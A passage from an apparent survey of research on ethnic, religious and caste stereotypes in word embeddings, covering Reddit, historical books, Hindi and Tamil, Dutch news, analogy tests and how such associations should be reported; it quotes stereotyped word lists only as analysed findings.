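The 300 adjectives with the highest scores are the ones most associated with Islam relative to Christianity, and the 300 with the lowest scores are the ones most associated with Christianity relative to Islam. K-means sorts each set into 45 clusters. Each cluster is labeled with the most common topic among its words, using USAS, a semantic dictionary that assigns English words to topics. If none of the words are in the dictionary, as often happens with slang, the cluster takes the label of the most similar cluster. The labels are then ranked by how many clusters have them.

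These are some of the results. The last column is the average sentiment of the words, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive):

| Label | Rank for Islam | Rank for Christianity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical names | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| Crime, law and order | 2 | 40 | −0.085 |
| Groups and affiliation | 3 | 20 | −0.012 |
| Politeness | 4 | none | −0.134 |
| Calm/violent/angry | 5 | none | −0.140 |
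| Religion and the supernatural | 13 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Anatomy and physiology | 22 | 4 | 0 |

The crime label covers words such as "terroristic", "misogynistic" and "uncivilized". The adjectives near Christianity are mostly neutral and include many denominations, such as "presbyterian" and "anglican". This difference is surprising in a forum for atheists, who might be expected to dislike both religions. A likely reason is that most of them knew Christianity from their own surroundings and could discuss its branches in detail, but knew Islam mainly from the news.

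The labels can mislead unless they are checked against the words they cover. The words under "Anatomy and physiology" are "biological", "evolutionary" and "genetic", which presumably come from arguments about creationism rather than discussion of bodies. The ranks also exaggerate the differences. There are only 45 clusters on each side and at least 40 ranked labels for Christianity, so many labels probably belong to one or two clusters, and the labels ranked 2 and 40 could differ by only a few clusters. Ferrer and colleagues call the analysis of this forum more suggestive than conclusive.

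They also applied the method to 13 million comments from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, using Garg and colleagues' surnames. Compared with white surnames, Hispanic ones were closest to adjectives such as "undocumented", "undeported" and "illegal". Another cluster contained "unscrupulous" and "undemocratic", and another "obese" and "unattractive". On average, the adjectives near Hispanic names were slightly more negative than those near white names (−0.043 against 0.002, $p$ = 0.024). Adjectives near Asian and Russian names did not differ significantly in sentiment from those near white names.

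Some of these associations may come from comments about individual politicians. The 20 Hispanic surnames include Cruz and Castro, and the comments date from 2015 and 2016, when Ted Cruz was running against Trump for the Republican nomination. That could explain "unscrupulous" but probably not "undeported". UBE also found "illegal immigrant" and "deported" near Hispanic first names in Google News, so this association is not limited to one political forum.

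### Two centuries of English books

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, used one embedding for each decade from 1800 to 1999, trained on about 850 billion words of English books in total. They represented each of 14 groups by a list of labels, such as "Europeans" and "Caucasians" for White people. To find the traits most specific to a group, they took each of about 400 personality traits, averaged its cosine similarity to the group's labels, and subtracted the same average for a comparison group.

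On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits in one decade were still in its top ten in the next. But Charlesworth and colleagues found much more continuity when they compared a group's cosines for all the traits over time. In this table, the first column of numbers shows the correlation between a group's cosines in the 1800s and the 1990s. The other columns show the correlation between the group's cosines and those of White people in the same decade.

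| Group | 1800s with 1990s | With White, 1800s | With White, 1900s | With White, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Asian | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Irish | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Native American | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

By the 1990s, books associated most of these groups with more of the same traits as White people than they had in 1800, though the path was not always steady. For Black people the correlation fell throughout the nineteenth century before it rose. Native Americans are the exception. (The general increase in similarity was less consistent when Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller collection with a better balance of genres.)

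The correlation between the 1800s and the 1990s was 0.73 for women and 0.58 for men, higher than for any ethnic group. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that societies organise themselves around gender more consistently than around race. But noise must explain part of the difference, because the correlation between the 1800s and the 1810s was only 0.67 for Native Americans, compared with 0.93 for women, and beliefs are unlikely to have changed that much in ten years. The labels for Native Americans were probably rarer, which makes their vectors less reliable. Noise is a poor explanation of the result for Hispanic people, because the correlation was 0.83 over the first ten years but only 0.31 over the whole period.

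Charlesworth and colleagues also found that the top traits of most groups became neither much more positive nor much more negative over 200 years, judged by modern ratings of the words. No ethnic group's top traits became significantly more positive, and those of Asian people and Native Americans became more negative. This conflicts with the surveys of Princeton students. In 1933, 75% of students chose "lazy" as a trait of Black Americans, but only 11% did between 2000 and 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people became less willing to admit to such beliefs while the language of books changed less.

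Word frequency is another possible reason. In their lists for the 1990s, seven of the top ten traits for Asian people were also in the top ten for Native Americans: "egotistical", "gullible", "suave", "inconsiderate", "fussy", "listless" and "glum". A shared stereotype seems unlikely to explain this combination. All seven words are fairly rare, whereas the top traits for White people in the same decade include common words such as "friendly", "accurate" and "intellectual". Word frequency could therefore explain the overlap, and it could also make a group's traits look permanently unpleasant.

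Garg and colleagues got a very different result for Asian people when they used surnames instead of labels in historical English text. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames, relative to White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "hateful" in the 1910s but "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in the 1990s. The adjectives overall shifted most between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. Garg and colleagues connect these shifts with the American immigration law of 1965 and the growth of a second generation of Asian Americans. The adjectives associated with Russian surnames shifted most in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, while those associated with Hispanic surnames changed gradually.

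A shift from outright insults to the milder stereotype of the quiet Asian American fits the history better than 200 years of unchanging negativity. But the surnames are mostly Chinese, and the adjectives associated with them in the 1990s still include "dissolute" and "haughty", which don't match that stereotype.

Charlesworth and colleagues also compared the groups with about 12,000 ordinary words. The words closest to Hispanic people concerned uprisings and unrest rather than food or music. They connect this with present-day fears about immigrants, but books about revolutions and wars of independence in Latin America seem a simpler explanation. Either way, Hispanic people are associated with uprisings in books and with tortillas in Google News, so neither set of words can be taken as the single stereotype of them.

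### Caste and work in India

Castes are hereditary social groups, ranked from high to low and traditionally tied to particular occupations. Dalits, whom other castes once treated as "untouchable", rank lowest. Many Indian surnames reveal caste or religion, so names can act as a proxy for either.

Malik, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, ran WEATs on a Hindi GloVe embedding. They used eight names for higher castes, such as Brahmin and Rajput, and eight for lower castes, such as Dalit and Jatav. One set of occupation words included the Hindi for trade, bookkeeper, physician and goldsmith, and the other included the Hindi for cleaning, washerman, barber and cobbler. The higher-caste names were closer to the first set of occupations, with an effect size of 1.44.

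Senthil Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Casteism in India, But not Racism*, compared well-paid and badly paid jobs in three embeddings. The results varied so much that two Hindi embeddings gave opposite answers:

| Study | Embedding | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | GloVe, Hindi | 1.44 |
| Senthil Kumar and colleagues | word2vec, Hindi | −0.38 |
| Senthil Kumar and colleagues | fastText, Hindi | 0.99 |
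| Senthil Kumar and colleagues | fastText, Tamil | 1.55 |

In fastText embeddings for Hindi and Tamil, "engineer", "scientist", "officer" and "teacher" were closer to higher castes, and "cobbler", "watchman" and "farmer" were closer to lower ones. The Tamil list for lower castes also had "sweeper" and "cemetery worker". Senthil Kumar and colleagues conclude that Hindi embeddings are less biased than Tamil ones about jobs, but the comparison is weak because they use different job lists for the two languages and give no $p$-values.

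These associations come partly from vocabulary. Some Hindi words name both an occupation and the caste that traditionally did it. Malik and colleagues say they excluded such words, for example "kumhar" (potter), from their caste test. But the test still includes "dhobi" (washerman), "naai" (barber) and "mallah" (boatman), which are also names of castes, and its higher-caste occupations include "pandit", a common title for a Brahmin. Any text that lists castes would bring these words together without mentioning anybody's job. Senthil Kumar and colleagues' caste words have a similar problem, because they include the ordinary words for "upper" and "lower". The Hindi word for "upper" also appears in the terms for "high court" and "higher education", which could bring it close to the words for well-paid professions.

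The double meanings reflect a real history of forced specialisation, so the association is not just an accident of language or a false belief. None of these studies compares the scores with employment figures for each caste, so they can't show whether the embeddings exaggerate the present division of work.

The results for pleasant and unpleasant words are even harder to interpret. Senthil Kumar and colleagues report effect sizes from 1.08 to 1.84, with lower castes closer to the unpleasant words, which they interpret as evidence of discrimination. The words closest to the lower castes include "assault", "murder", "oppressed" and "persecuted" in Hindi, and "downtrodden" and "enslaved" in Tamil. These words describe what other people have done to Dalits, so the association could come from reports that condemn the violence.

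### Rural jobs and local word lists

Malik and colleagues also tested stereotypes about rural life by comparing urban occupations, such as engineer, lawyer and banker, with rural ones, such as farmer, herdsman and blacksmith. With adjectives they had chosen for Hindi, such as those for "rich", "knowledgeable", "poor" and "ignorant", the effect size was 1.58 in favour of the urban jobs. With attribute words translated from English tests, it was −0.08, which is close to zero.

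Malik and colleagues take this as proof that researchers need word lists made for each culture. They are right that translation often fails. Hindi has no single word for "cousin", for example, and "NASA" is a poor stand-in for science in Hindi text. But the translated words seem to come from a test of general pleasantness, while many of the words chosen for Hindi concern wealth, strength and education. The two results are compatible because the embedding may link farmers with poverty and lack of schooling without linking them with unpleasantness in general. Farmers earn less than engineers on average, so a link with poverty could reflect that difference in income.

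The rural test also overlaps with the caste test. It uses the same adjectives that Malik and colleagues used for caste, and its list of rural jobs includes several traditional caste occupations. One of these is "kumhar", which they gave as an example of a caste name to avoid. Some of the apparent bias against the countryside could therefore be bias against low castes.

Locally chosen word lists have a drawback too, because researchers who pick words to fit a stereotype tend to get a larger effect than those who pick them for another reason. In Malik and colleagues' tests of religion, Hindu surnames were closer to positive adjectives and Muslim surnames to negative ones. The effect size was 0.93 with translated adjectives and 1.55 with local ones such as "violent", "cruel" and "uneducated". The larger number shows that the embedding contains the particular stereotype the researchers had in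 mind, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Do the Hindi results hold in other languages?

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the WEAT to 24 languages and repeated Malik and colleagues' tests on several languages used in India. The associations with religion and caste were strong in Hindi fastText. Most of the tests found no significant association in fastText or BERT for Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi, Telugu, Urdu and English.

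This is weaker evidence of a difference between languages than it looks, because the original lists were made for Hindi and have only seven to nine words each. They may fit other languages badly or be too short to detect anything. *AmchiBias* (2026), a study of smaller communities in the Indian state of Goa, makes a bad fit more plausible. It tested language models with pairs of sentences about groups in Goa, where a score of 50% means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. For caste, five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% in English, and three of the scores were significant. In Konkani, the local language, three models designed for Indian languages scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. One explanation in *AmchiBias* is that Konkani speakers have their own names for castes, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin, which the models have rarely seen.

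A few of Mukherjee and colleagues' results were in the opposite direction. In a multilingual contextual model, negative adjectives were associated with Muslim terms in Hindi (effect size 0.97) but with Hindu terms in Bengali (−1.18). Most Hindi speakers are Hindus and most Bengali speakers are Muslims, so in both languages the associations favoured the majority's religion. This is what one would expect if the associations depend on who writes the text, but with only two languages it could easily be a coincidence, and the model is not a static embedding.

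Associations that seem universal may not hold in every language. Psychologists use flowers and insects as a harmless test of pleasantness because they expect nearly everyone to prefer flowers. In a model trained only on Thai, however, Mukherjee and colleagues found that insects were more strongly associated with pleasantness than flowers were. They suggest this is because some Thais regard insects as a delicacy, although their Thai annotator said only that eating insects was common, not that people particularly liked it.

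### Minorities in Dutch and German news

In *Clouded reality* (2020), Kroon, Trilling and colleagues trained embeddings on more than three million Dutch newspaper articles. Words for Moroccans were close to words for negative characteristics and social problems, but words for Belgians were not. Both are foreign nationalities in the Netherlands, so general hostility to foreigners can't explain the difference. Kroon and colleagues attribute it to cultural distance. The two groups also differ in income, religion and reasons for migrating, and comparing only two nationalities can't separate these causes.

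*Priming effects of emotion based group stigmatization in the news* (Müller et al., 2026) summarises a similar result from German news, where groups from poorer and culturally more distant countries were more strongly associated with negative attributes. This comparison covers many more groups, which makes the pattern more convincing, but poverty and cultural distance tend to go together.

Other studies of Dutch news measured specific kinds of negative association. *Guilty by association* (2021) found that minorities were close to words for low status and threat, two kinds of stereotype that psychologists have found in many societies. *Who's to fear?* used more than two million articles published in five newspapers between 2008 and 2018. It found that the nationalities most common among asylum seekers were closer than Western nationalities to words for sexual threat. The result also held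 for names, and the association between Arabic names and sexual threat grew.

*Guilty by association* also compared the news with statistics on how well minorities were integrated in Dutch society. The news and the statistics diverged over time, and the study concludes that the associations come from how newspapers produce news rather than from events in society. This evidence is more direct than in most studies of ethnic associations, because the study checks the embeddings against outside figures for the same country. But integration statistics describe whole populations and news describes unusual events, so some gap between them is normal even in an unprejudiced newspaper.

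*Contextualized word embeddings expose ethnic biases in news* (2024) found ethnic bias in a large collection of Dutch news with both word2vec and a method based on BERT, so the associations don't depend on static embeddings. The agreement among all these Dutch studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent, because they drew on the same national press and probably on many of the same articles.

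### Regions within a country

There is much less research on regional stereotypes. Shi (2026), in *Examining Regional Stereotypes in Doubao v1.6*, had a Chinese chatbot complete stories and calls studies of regional stereotypes in language models relatively scarce. *BhashaKritika* (2025) uses a WEAT for regional and linguistic groups, with hand-picked lists of about 18 to 20 words each, to check artificially generated Hindi text.

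Senthil Kumar and colleagues tested Hindi fastText embeddings for prejudice against people from north-east India, whom other Indians often insult as foreigners. They used two slurs and the words for "Chinese" and "Nepali" to represent north-east Indians, and compared these with words for other Indians. The effect size was −0.36, opposite to the expected direction, and they conclude that the embeddings are free of racism. The test can't support that conclusion, because "Chinese" and "Nepali" normally refer to people and things from China and Nepal, so their vectors contain little information about north-east Indians. Surnames or place names from the region would make a better test.

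*Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (2025) covers ethnicity, gender and economic status, but not region, in state-controlled media from 1950 to 2019. It reports large differences from Western text on all three. Some difference in economic status is to be expected, because official language in Mao's China praised poor peasants, whereas "helpless" was the trait most specific to the poor in every decade of Charlesworth and colleagues' English books. An embedding of state media reflects what officials wanted people to read, which may be far from what people believed.

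### Which patterns recur

The most consistent finding is that embeddings trained on text written mainly by a majority place certain religious or immigrant minorities near words for crime and violence. This pattern appears for Muslims in the *New York Times* and on r/atheism, for Moroccans and Arabic names in Dutch newspapers, and for Hispanic names on r/The_Donald and in Google News. The Hindi results for Muslims, where the adjectives include "violent" and "cruel", are consistent with it, as are Rozado's results for Muslims and Christians in seven English embeddings. These studies differ in language, algorithm and group words, although the two English studies of Islam share their word lists. Hardly any could have found the opposite pattern, a majority placed near words for its own crimes, because they tested minorities against words chosen for the purpose.

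The link between low castes and low-paid work appears in Hindi and Tamil and in two kinds of embedding, but not in the Hindi word2vec embedding. It probably reflects a real pattern in Indian text, though its size is uncertain. Other associations look specific to one corpus, such as the link between Christianity and "evolutionary" on r/atheism and the link between Hispanic people and uprisings in English books.

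UBE's results for food, sport and money have almost no counterpart outside English. The obvious way to fill this gap would be to run UBE in other languages, and fastText already offers embeddings for 157 languages. The method would first need some changes, because it separates ordinary words from names partly by their lower-case spelling. Hindi script has no capital letters, and German capitalises every noun, so UBE would discard nearly all the German words for foods and jobs.

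## When does an association count as prejudice, and how should it be reported?

UBE uses the same formula to list both "rupees" and "slum" near the group of names that includes Kamal, Maryam and Rohan. Many people would object to the link with slums, but few to the link with rupees. The strength of an association can't explain the difference. In the GloVe embedding that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. That harmless association was slightly stronger than the troubling one between European American names and pleasant words, which had an effect size of 1.41.

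### Neutral, problematic or "veridical"

In the abstract of their *Science* paper, Caliskan and colleagues call associations with flowers and insects "morally neutral" and associations with race or gender "problematic". They call a third kind "simply veridical", or factually accurate, because it matches how many women hold each job or have each name.

The labels "problematic" and "veridical" overlap. The link between female names and family words would count as problematic, and the link between female words and nursing as veridical, yet both are about the work women do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention that implicit beliefs about gender and gender gaps in employment may reinforce each other, so an association that matches employment statistics can still be problematic.

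The same draft defines bias as prior information, which any intelligent system needs, and prejudice as bias that does harm, rather than as a negative attitude to a group. Prejudice is therefore "identifiable only by its negative consequences", and no algorithm can remove it without help from people who know the society. By this definition, a list of words near a name can never establish prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues can apply the term to their results on race only because the résumé experiment had found a negative consequence for people with those names.

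Kozlowski and colleagues accept that embeddings contain harmful stereotypes, but attribute them to the culture that produced the text. They see little reason for sociologists who study that culture to "de-bias" an embedding, because removing the stereotypes would remove the evidence. That argument is convincing for sociologists' purposes. But they also write that embeddings "accurately reflect" the culture, and their own survey supports that claim much better for gender than for race and jobs.

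In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Arvind Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, applies a similar view to engineering. He would treat biases as part of the language and set explicit rules for what a system may do with them, rather than try to sanitise the language.

Swinger and colleagues call many of UBE's associations offensive, and some racist or sexist, but write that deciding which biases are problematic is "ultimately application specific". The two statements are compatible, since the link between Miguel and "smuggler" is useful to someone studying how newspapers cover immigration but is a defect in software that ranks job applicants.

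### What "bias" leaves unsaid

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bias". Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings. They found no apparent moral concern behind 32% of the papers, many of which dealt with system performance. Papers also used "racial bias" for things as different as the closeness of African American names to unpleasant words and software that marks tweets in African American English as offensive. The names result concerns how people write about a group, while the software penalises what members of the group write.

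Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly, from representational harm, in which it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite unmeasured effects on systems built with the embeddings as a reason for the work.

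Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as serious in its own right, and saying which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. On this view, an embedding that places the phrase "illegal immigrant" near the names Miguel and Yareli could be harmful even if no employer ever uses it. They cite efforts to drop "illegal" from everyday talk about immigration because the word dehumanises people.

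An embedding is a table of numbers that hardly anyone reads, so its associations can demean people only when a product displays them or a researcher publishes them. It therefore matters how researchers present their results.

### Can an accurate association wrong someone?

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Johnson (2020) imagines a program that uses people's ages to predict whether they are good with computers. The training data might be misleading because the programmer collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home to use social media, or because a prejudiced person wrongly labelled older people as bad with computers. But even accurate data could show that older people do worse on average, and discrimination could have caused that pattern. Collecting better data would not help in that case.

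The caste associations in Hindi and Tamil are a real example of Johnson's point. Employment figures might well show that Dalits are more likely to work as sweepers, but this would reflect a long history of forcing them into that work. Software that used the association to recommend jobs would help to keep them in it.

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares two theories of what makes something a bias. In the functional theory, which Johnson supports, a bias is whatever guides a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence allows several. For example, the assumption built into human vision that light comes from above counts as a bias, though it is usually correct and harmless. In Thomas Kelly's norm-theoretic account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so every bias is bad in some respect.

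Johnson's main example is Mary, whose application to study mathematics fails three times. One evaluator believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. Another believes in equality but finds Mary somehow unsuitable. The third is a program trained on data about which past students had successful careers. Even if the data are correct, rejecting Mary because most of the successful students were men ignores better evidence, such as good grades, and arguably fails to treat her with respect.

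Kelly's account is useful for embeddings because it requires a researcher to say which norm an association violates. An embedding that links "Rohan" with rupees follows its corpus faithfully, so it is unbiased by that norm, but it violates the norm of describing Americans correctly. Whether it also violates a norm of respect depends on how people use it.

An accurate association can wrong people when it perpetuates an old injustice, or when someone uses it to judge an individual despite having better evidence available. However, Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that discouraging a system from relying on such patterns risks making it less accurate, and that no purely algorithmic solution exists. Sutton and colleagues' debiased embedding illustrates this loss of accuracy, since its gender associations no longer followed British employment.

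### Four words near the same names

"Rupees", "cricketer", "shopkeeper" and "slum" all lie near the group with Kamal, Maryam and Rohan. For each word, different evidence would point to a fact about these people, a shared belief about them, a pattern of news coverage or a slight:

| Word | Fact | Belief | News coverage | Slight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rupees | Most people with these names live where rupees are the currency | Americans assume that someone called Rohan is a foreigner | The link fades in an embedding trained only on US newspapers | A company treats its American customers with these names as foreigners |
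| cricketer | People with these names play cricket more than others in the same country | People expect someone called Rohan to play cricket | The link fades without the sports pages | People with these names find the assumption belittling |
| shopkeeper | Employment figures show more shopkeepers among them | People overestimate how many shopkeepers are South Asian | "Shopkeeper" is near the names but "store owner" is not | A job site steers qualified applicants towards shop work |
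| slum | Housing figures show more of them living in slums | People overestimate how many live in slums | The names belong to officials and reporters as often as to residents | Writers use the word to demean the residents |

"Rupees" is the easiest case. A survey would have to ask about Americans called Rohan, because asking people to match names with currencies only tests their knowledge of geography. The word has no negative meaning, but a shop that showed prices in rupees to an American called Rohan could still offend him.

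As with "cornerback", team lists can't show how many people with the names associated with "cricketer" play the sport. Cricket is also an English sport, and when Swinger and colleagues used surnames, the words listed for the group with Burgess and Hatton included the related word "cricket". So even in this one embedding, the sport isn't specific to South Asian names.

The association between "shopkeeper" and South Asian names could plausibly reflect actual employment, people's beliefs and the word choice of Indian newspapers at once. An easy way to start separating these would be to compare "shopkeeper" with "store owner", which means nearly the same but is more common in American English. If only "shopkeeper" is close to the names, the cause is probably the variety of English rather than the job. Researchers could then ask people, in a survey like Joseph and Morgan's, what percentage of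 shopkeepers are South Asian. If the average guess matched the employment figures, the belief would be accurate but still a stereotype.

For "slum", the tone of the articles matters most. A researcher who doesn't have the original articles would have to judge their tone from similar Indian newspapers from the same years. Even if those newspapers were sympathetic, an American called Maryam could reasonably dislike seeing the name listed beside "slum".

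News coverage is the best-supported explanation for all four words, though nobody has tested it directly. An association can come from a fact, a belief, a pattern of coverage, or several of these at once. But whether it is a slight depends on what the writers meant or how it affects people, so statistics alone can't settle the question. For example, the link between Dalits and sweeping may be accurate and still be degrading. The link with rupees offends almost nobody, even though it is false of most Americans called Rohan.

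### How offensive did people find the associations?

Swinger and colleagues had 13 to 15 crowd workers rate associations for "political incorrectness" on a scale from 1 (inoffensive, politically correct or just random) to 7 ("politically incorrect, possibly very offensive"). They included only associations for which the workers' most common choice of name group had matched UBE's.

They report the results as percentages, 35% for Google News, 38% for fastText and 24% for GloVe. But they describe these figures in one place as mean ratings and in another as the fraction rated offensive, and they don't explain how they turned a seven-point scale into a percentage. The two readings give quite different pictures:

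| Embedding | Reported figure | If it is a mean rescaled to 0–100%, the mean rating | If it is a share of the rated associations, the share of all those in the 12 strongest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 38% | 3.3 | 30% |
| Google News | 35% | 3.1 | 25% |
| GloVe | 24% | 2.4 | 12% |

If the figures are rescaled means, the average association scored below the scale's midpoint of 4 in every embedding. If they are shares, up to three in ten of the strongest associations both matched a stereotype and offended people. Either way, the figures don't apply to all 235 significant associations in Google News, because the workers saw only the strongest categories.

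The highest-rated associations show how much context matters. For GloVe, they include "turban", "saree" and "hijab", which are ordinary clothes, associated with a group of names that includes Amina and Rani. The raters probably objected to reducing people to these clothes rather than to the words themselves. For Google News, they include "subcontinent", but it was in a set with "tribesmen" and "miscreants", and the raters apparently judged each set as a whole.

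The ratings also provide little evidence about harm to people with these names, because Swinger and colleagues recruited workers in the United States who could recognise the names rather than people who have them. Blodgett and colleagues recommend studying the experiences of the communities a system affects, which for this embedding would mean asking people called Rohan or Dashaun.

### Deciding what to print

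UBE's output includes slurs about race, sexuality, transgender people and mental ability. Swinger and colleagues masked most of the letters of these slurs in their tables, though an appendix spells several of them out. A report can't mask the associations themselves, because readers need to see the words to judge them.

An early draft by Swinger et al. showed names and words in the same table. Some colleagues were taken aback and pointed out that people might be especially offended to find their own name above a column of insulting stereotypes. The published version therefore heads each column of words with a code such as "F6" and lists the names in a separate table. Swinger et al. acknowledge that this makes the results less transparent, but it lets readers choose whether to look up the names. It also makes mistakes harder to spot, because a reader who sees "mosque" and "rupees" under "F6"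 must turn to another table to learn that, according to the name statistics, most of the group is white.

The minimum of 1,000 births per name was also an ethical safeguard, meant to prevent a name from identifying one person. It works less well in the embedding, because thousands of people may share a name that newspapers use almost entirely for one celebrity. The name's associations will then mostly come from coverage of that person.

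Swinger and colleagues considered publishing only the ratings, without the word tables, but decided that this could hide the problem they wanted to expose. The decision seems right. A reader who knew only that 35% of the associations were rated offensive could not see whether a group was associated with "tortillas" or "aggravated robbery", or suggest that "rupees" appears because of Indian newspapers. Microsoft's blog post also prints the words, under a warning, so that engineers know about them before using an embedding.

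### Giving a mixed group an ethnic label

Neither "South Asian" nor "Muslim" fits the whole of group F6. "Muslim" fits "mosque", "halal" and "hijab", while "South Asian" fits "rupees", "sari" and "cricketer". Replacing "F6" with either label would present some of these words as evidence about a population to which many of the names don't belong.

An average can also hide which names an association comes from. Suppose a group has 100 names, of which 40 have an average cosine of 0.19 with "mosque" and 60 have an average of 0.04. The group's average is 0.10. If every other group averages 0.06, UBE assigns "mosque" to this one, even though 60 of its names are, on average, less close to the word than names in the other groups. Reporting each name's cosine, or at least the spread, would show this.

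Labels can also make an argument circular. A researcher might see "kosher" and "synagogue" near some names and label the names Jewish for that reason. Reporting that Jewish names lie near "kosher" would then only repeat the reason for the label. The label needs independent support, such as census data or the judgement of people who know the names but haven't seen the nearby words.

### Analogies that can't give the expected answer

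The best-known examples of bias in embeddings are analogies. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced their debiasing method, takes its title from one. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", the standard program looks for the word $d$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(d,\text{woman})-\cos(d,\text{man})+\cos(d,\text{doctor})$$

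However, the usual code refuses to return any of the three words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out that it therefore cannot answer "doctor", which is arguably what an unbiased embedding should give. These invented cosines show the effect:

| Candidate | With "woman" | With "man" | With "doctor" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
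| doctor | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

"Doctor" has the higher total, but the code excludes it and returns "nurse".

When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words as answers to analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the Google News embedding returned "doctor" for "doctor" and "computer programmer" for "computer programmer". With the input words barred, it returned "homemaker" for "computer programmer". For "doctor", it returned "nurse" when the question used "he" and "she", but "gynecologist" when it used "man" and "woman". *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) repeats the criticism that barring the input words makes embeddings look more biased than they are.

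An analogy query is a poor test of bias whether or not the program is allowed to return a word from the query. If it is allowed to, an answer of "doctor" to a query containing "doctor" isn't evidence of fairness, because a word's cosine with itself is 1, which gives "doctor" a large advantage over every other candidate. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, allowing input words as answers cut accuracy from 71% to 21%, mostly because the program gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

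Bolukbasi and colleagues devised another formula, which searches for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "he" and "she". Its results depend on arbitrary settings, such as how many words it searches. With "man", "woman" and "doctor", Nissim and colleagues got "nurse" when they searched the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" when they searched the top 50,000 and "gynecologist" when they searched the top 100,000.

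Analogies about ethnicity and religion have had worse problems. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries backwards. The result in their title was really "Caucasian is to criminal as Black is to police", the opposite of what they reported. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but Nissim and colleagues found that the answers they reported were often far from the top of the list. These are some of the queries, rerun on Manzini and colleagues' own embeddings with no words excluded:

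| Reported analogy | Average rank of the reported answer | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jew is to journalist as Muslim is to terrorist | 1.6 | terrorist |
| Caucasian is to lawful as Black is to criminal | 2.0 | lawful |
| Asian is to yuppie as Caucasian is to hillbilly | 5.0 | yuppie |
| Black is to homeless as Caucasian is to servicemen | 211.6 | homeless |
| Christian is to familial as Muslim is to warzone | 7,172 | familial |

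The link between Muslims and terrorism held up even without the restriction. But someone who reads down the list to the 7,172nd answer can find an offensive completion for almost any query. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they advise researchers who report the answer at rank 10, for example, to show the nine above it too.

Their advice also applies to UBE. UBE selects words by a fixed rule, which prevents this kind of hand-picking, but it shows only three for each group and category. A journalist can still quote just one, such as "smuggler", and even all three might give a different impression from the twenty highest-scoring words.

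### What a sound report states

A better summary of UBE's result than "AI links Indians with slums" would be: "In an embedding trained on Google News, 'slum' is one of the three place words that best distinguish 317 first names, including Kamal, Maryam and Rohan, from other American first names. Some of the 317 are South Asian, and others are Muslim names from elsewhere. The news apparently included Indian papers, and nobody has tested whether the link remains without them."

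A full report of such an association should state:

- which text and algorithm produced the embedding, and which countries and years the text covers, as far as anyone knows
- which names or labels stand for the group, how the researcher chose them, and what evidence supports any ethnic or religious label
- which other groups the comparison uses
- how many words and categories the researcher examined, with scores for the highest-ranked words, including the dull ones
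- which words the code excluded from the possible answers
- which explanations the researcher tested against outside evidence, and which remain guesses
- if the report calls the association harmful, who suffers the harm, how and in what use of the embedding

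## Do the associations affect systems that use embeddings?

Swinger and colleagues argue that deleting applicants' names would not be enough to make hiring software ignore sex and race, because other words on an application can carry the same information. In the Google News embedding, "volleyball" is closer to "hostess" than "cornerback" is, but "cornerback" is closer to "cab driver". Software that matches applications to jobs by the similarity of their words could therefore steer a volleyball player and a football player towards different jobs without seeing either name, because the sport would act as a proxy, a feature that indirectly reveals group membership.

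No published study seems to have traced an association of this kind from an embedding to a decision about a person. Research on working systems, mostly about gender, has found that the systems pick up some associations from embeddings, but that the strength of an association is usually a poor guide to how it affects a system's output.

### A sport in place of a name

To count such links, Swinger and colleagues take two name groups, such as the ones with Amanda and Dashaun, and two word categories, such as jobs and sports. Let $\vec p_1$ and $\vec p_2$ be the average vectors of the three job words that UBE picked for each group, and let $\vec q_1$ and $\vec q_2$ be the averages for the sports words. Swinger and colleagues call the combination a "potential indirect bias" if

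$$(\vec p_1-\vec p_2)\cdot(\vec q_1-\vec q_2)>0$$

With one word per set instead of three, the formula needs only four cosines. These are invented:

| | volleyball | cornerback |
|---|---|---|
| hostess | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| cab driver | 0.05 | 0.12 |

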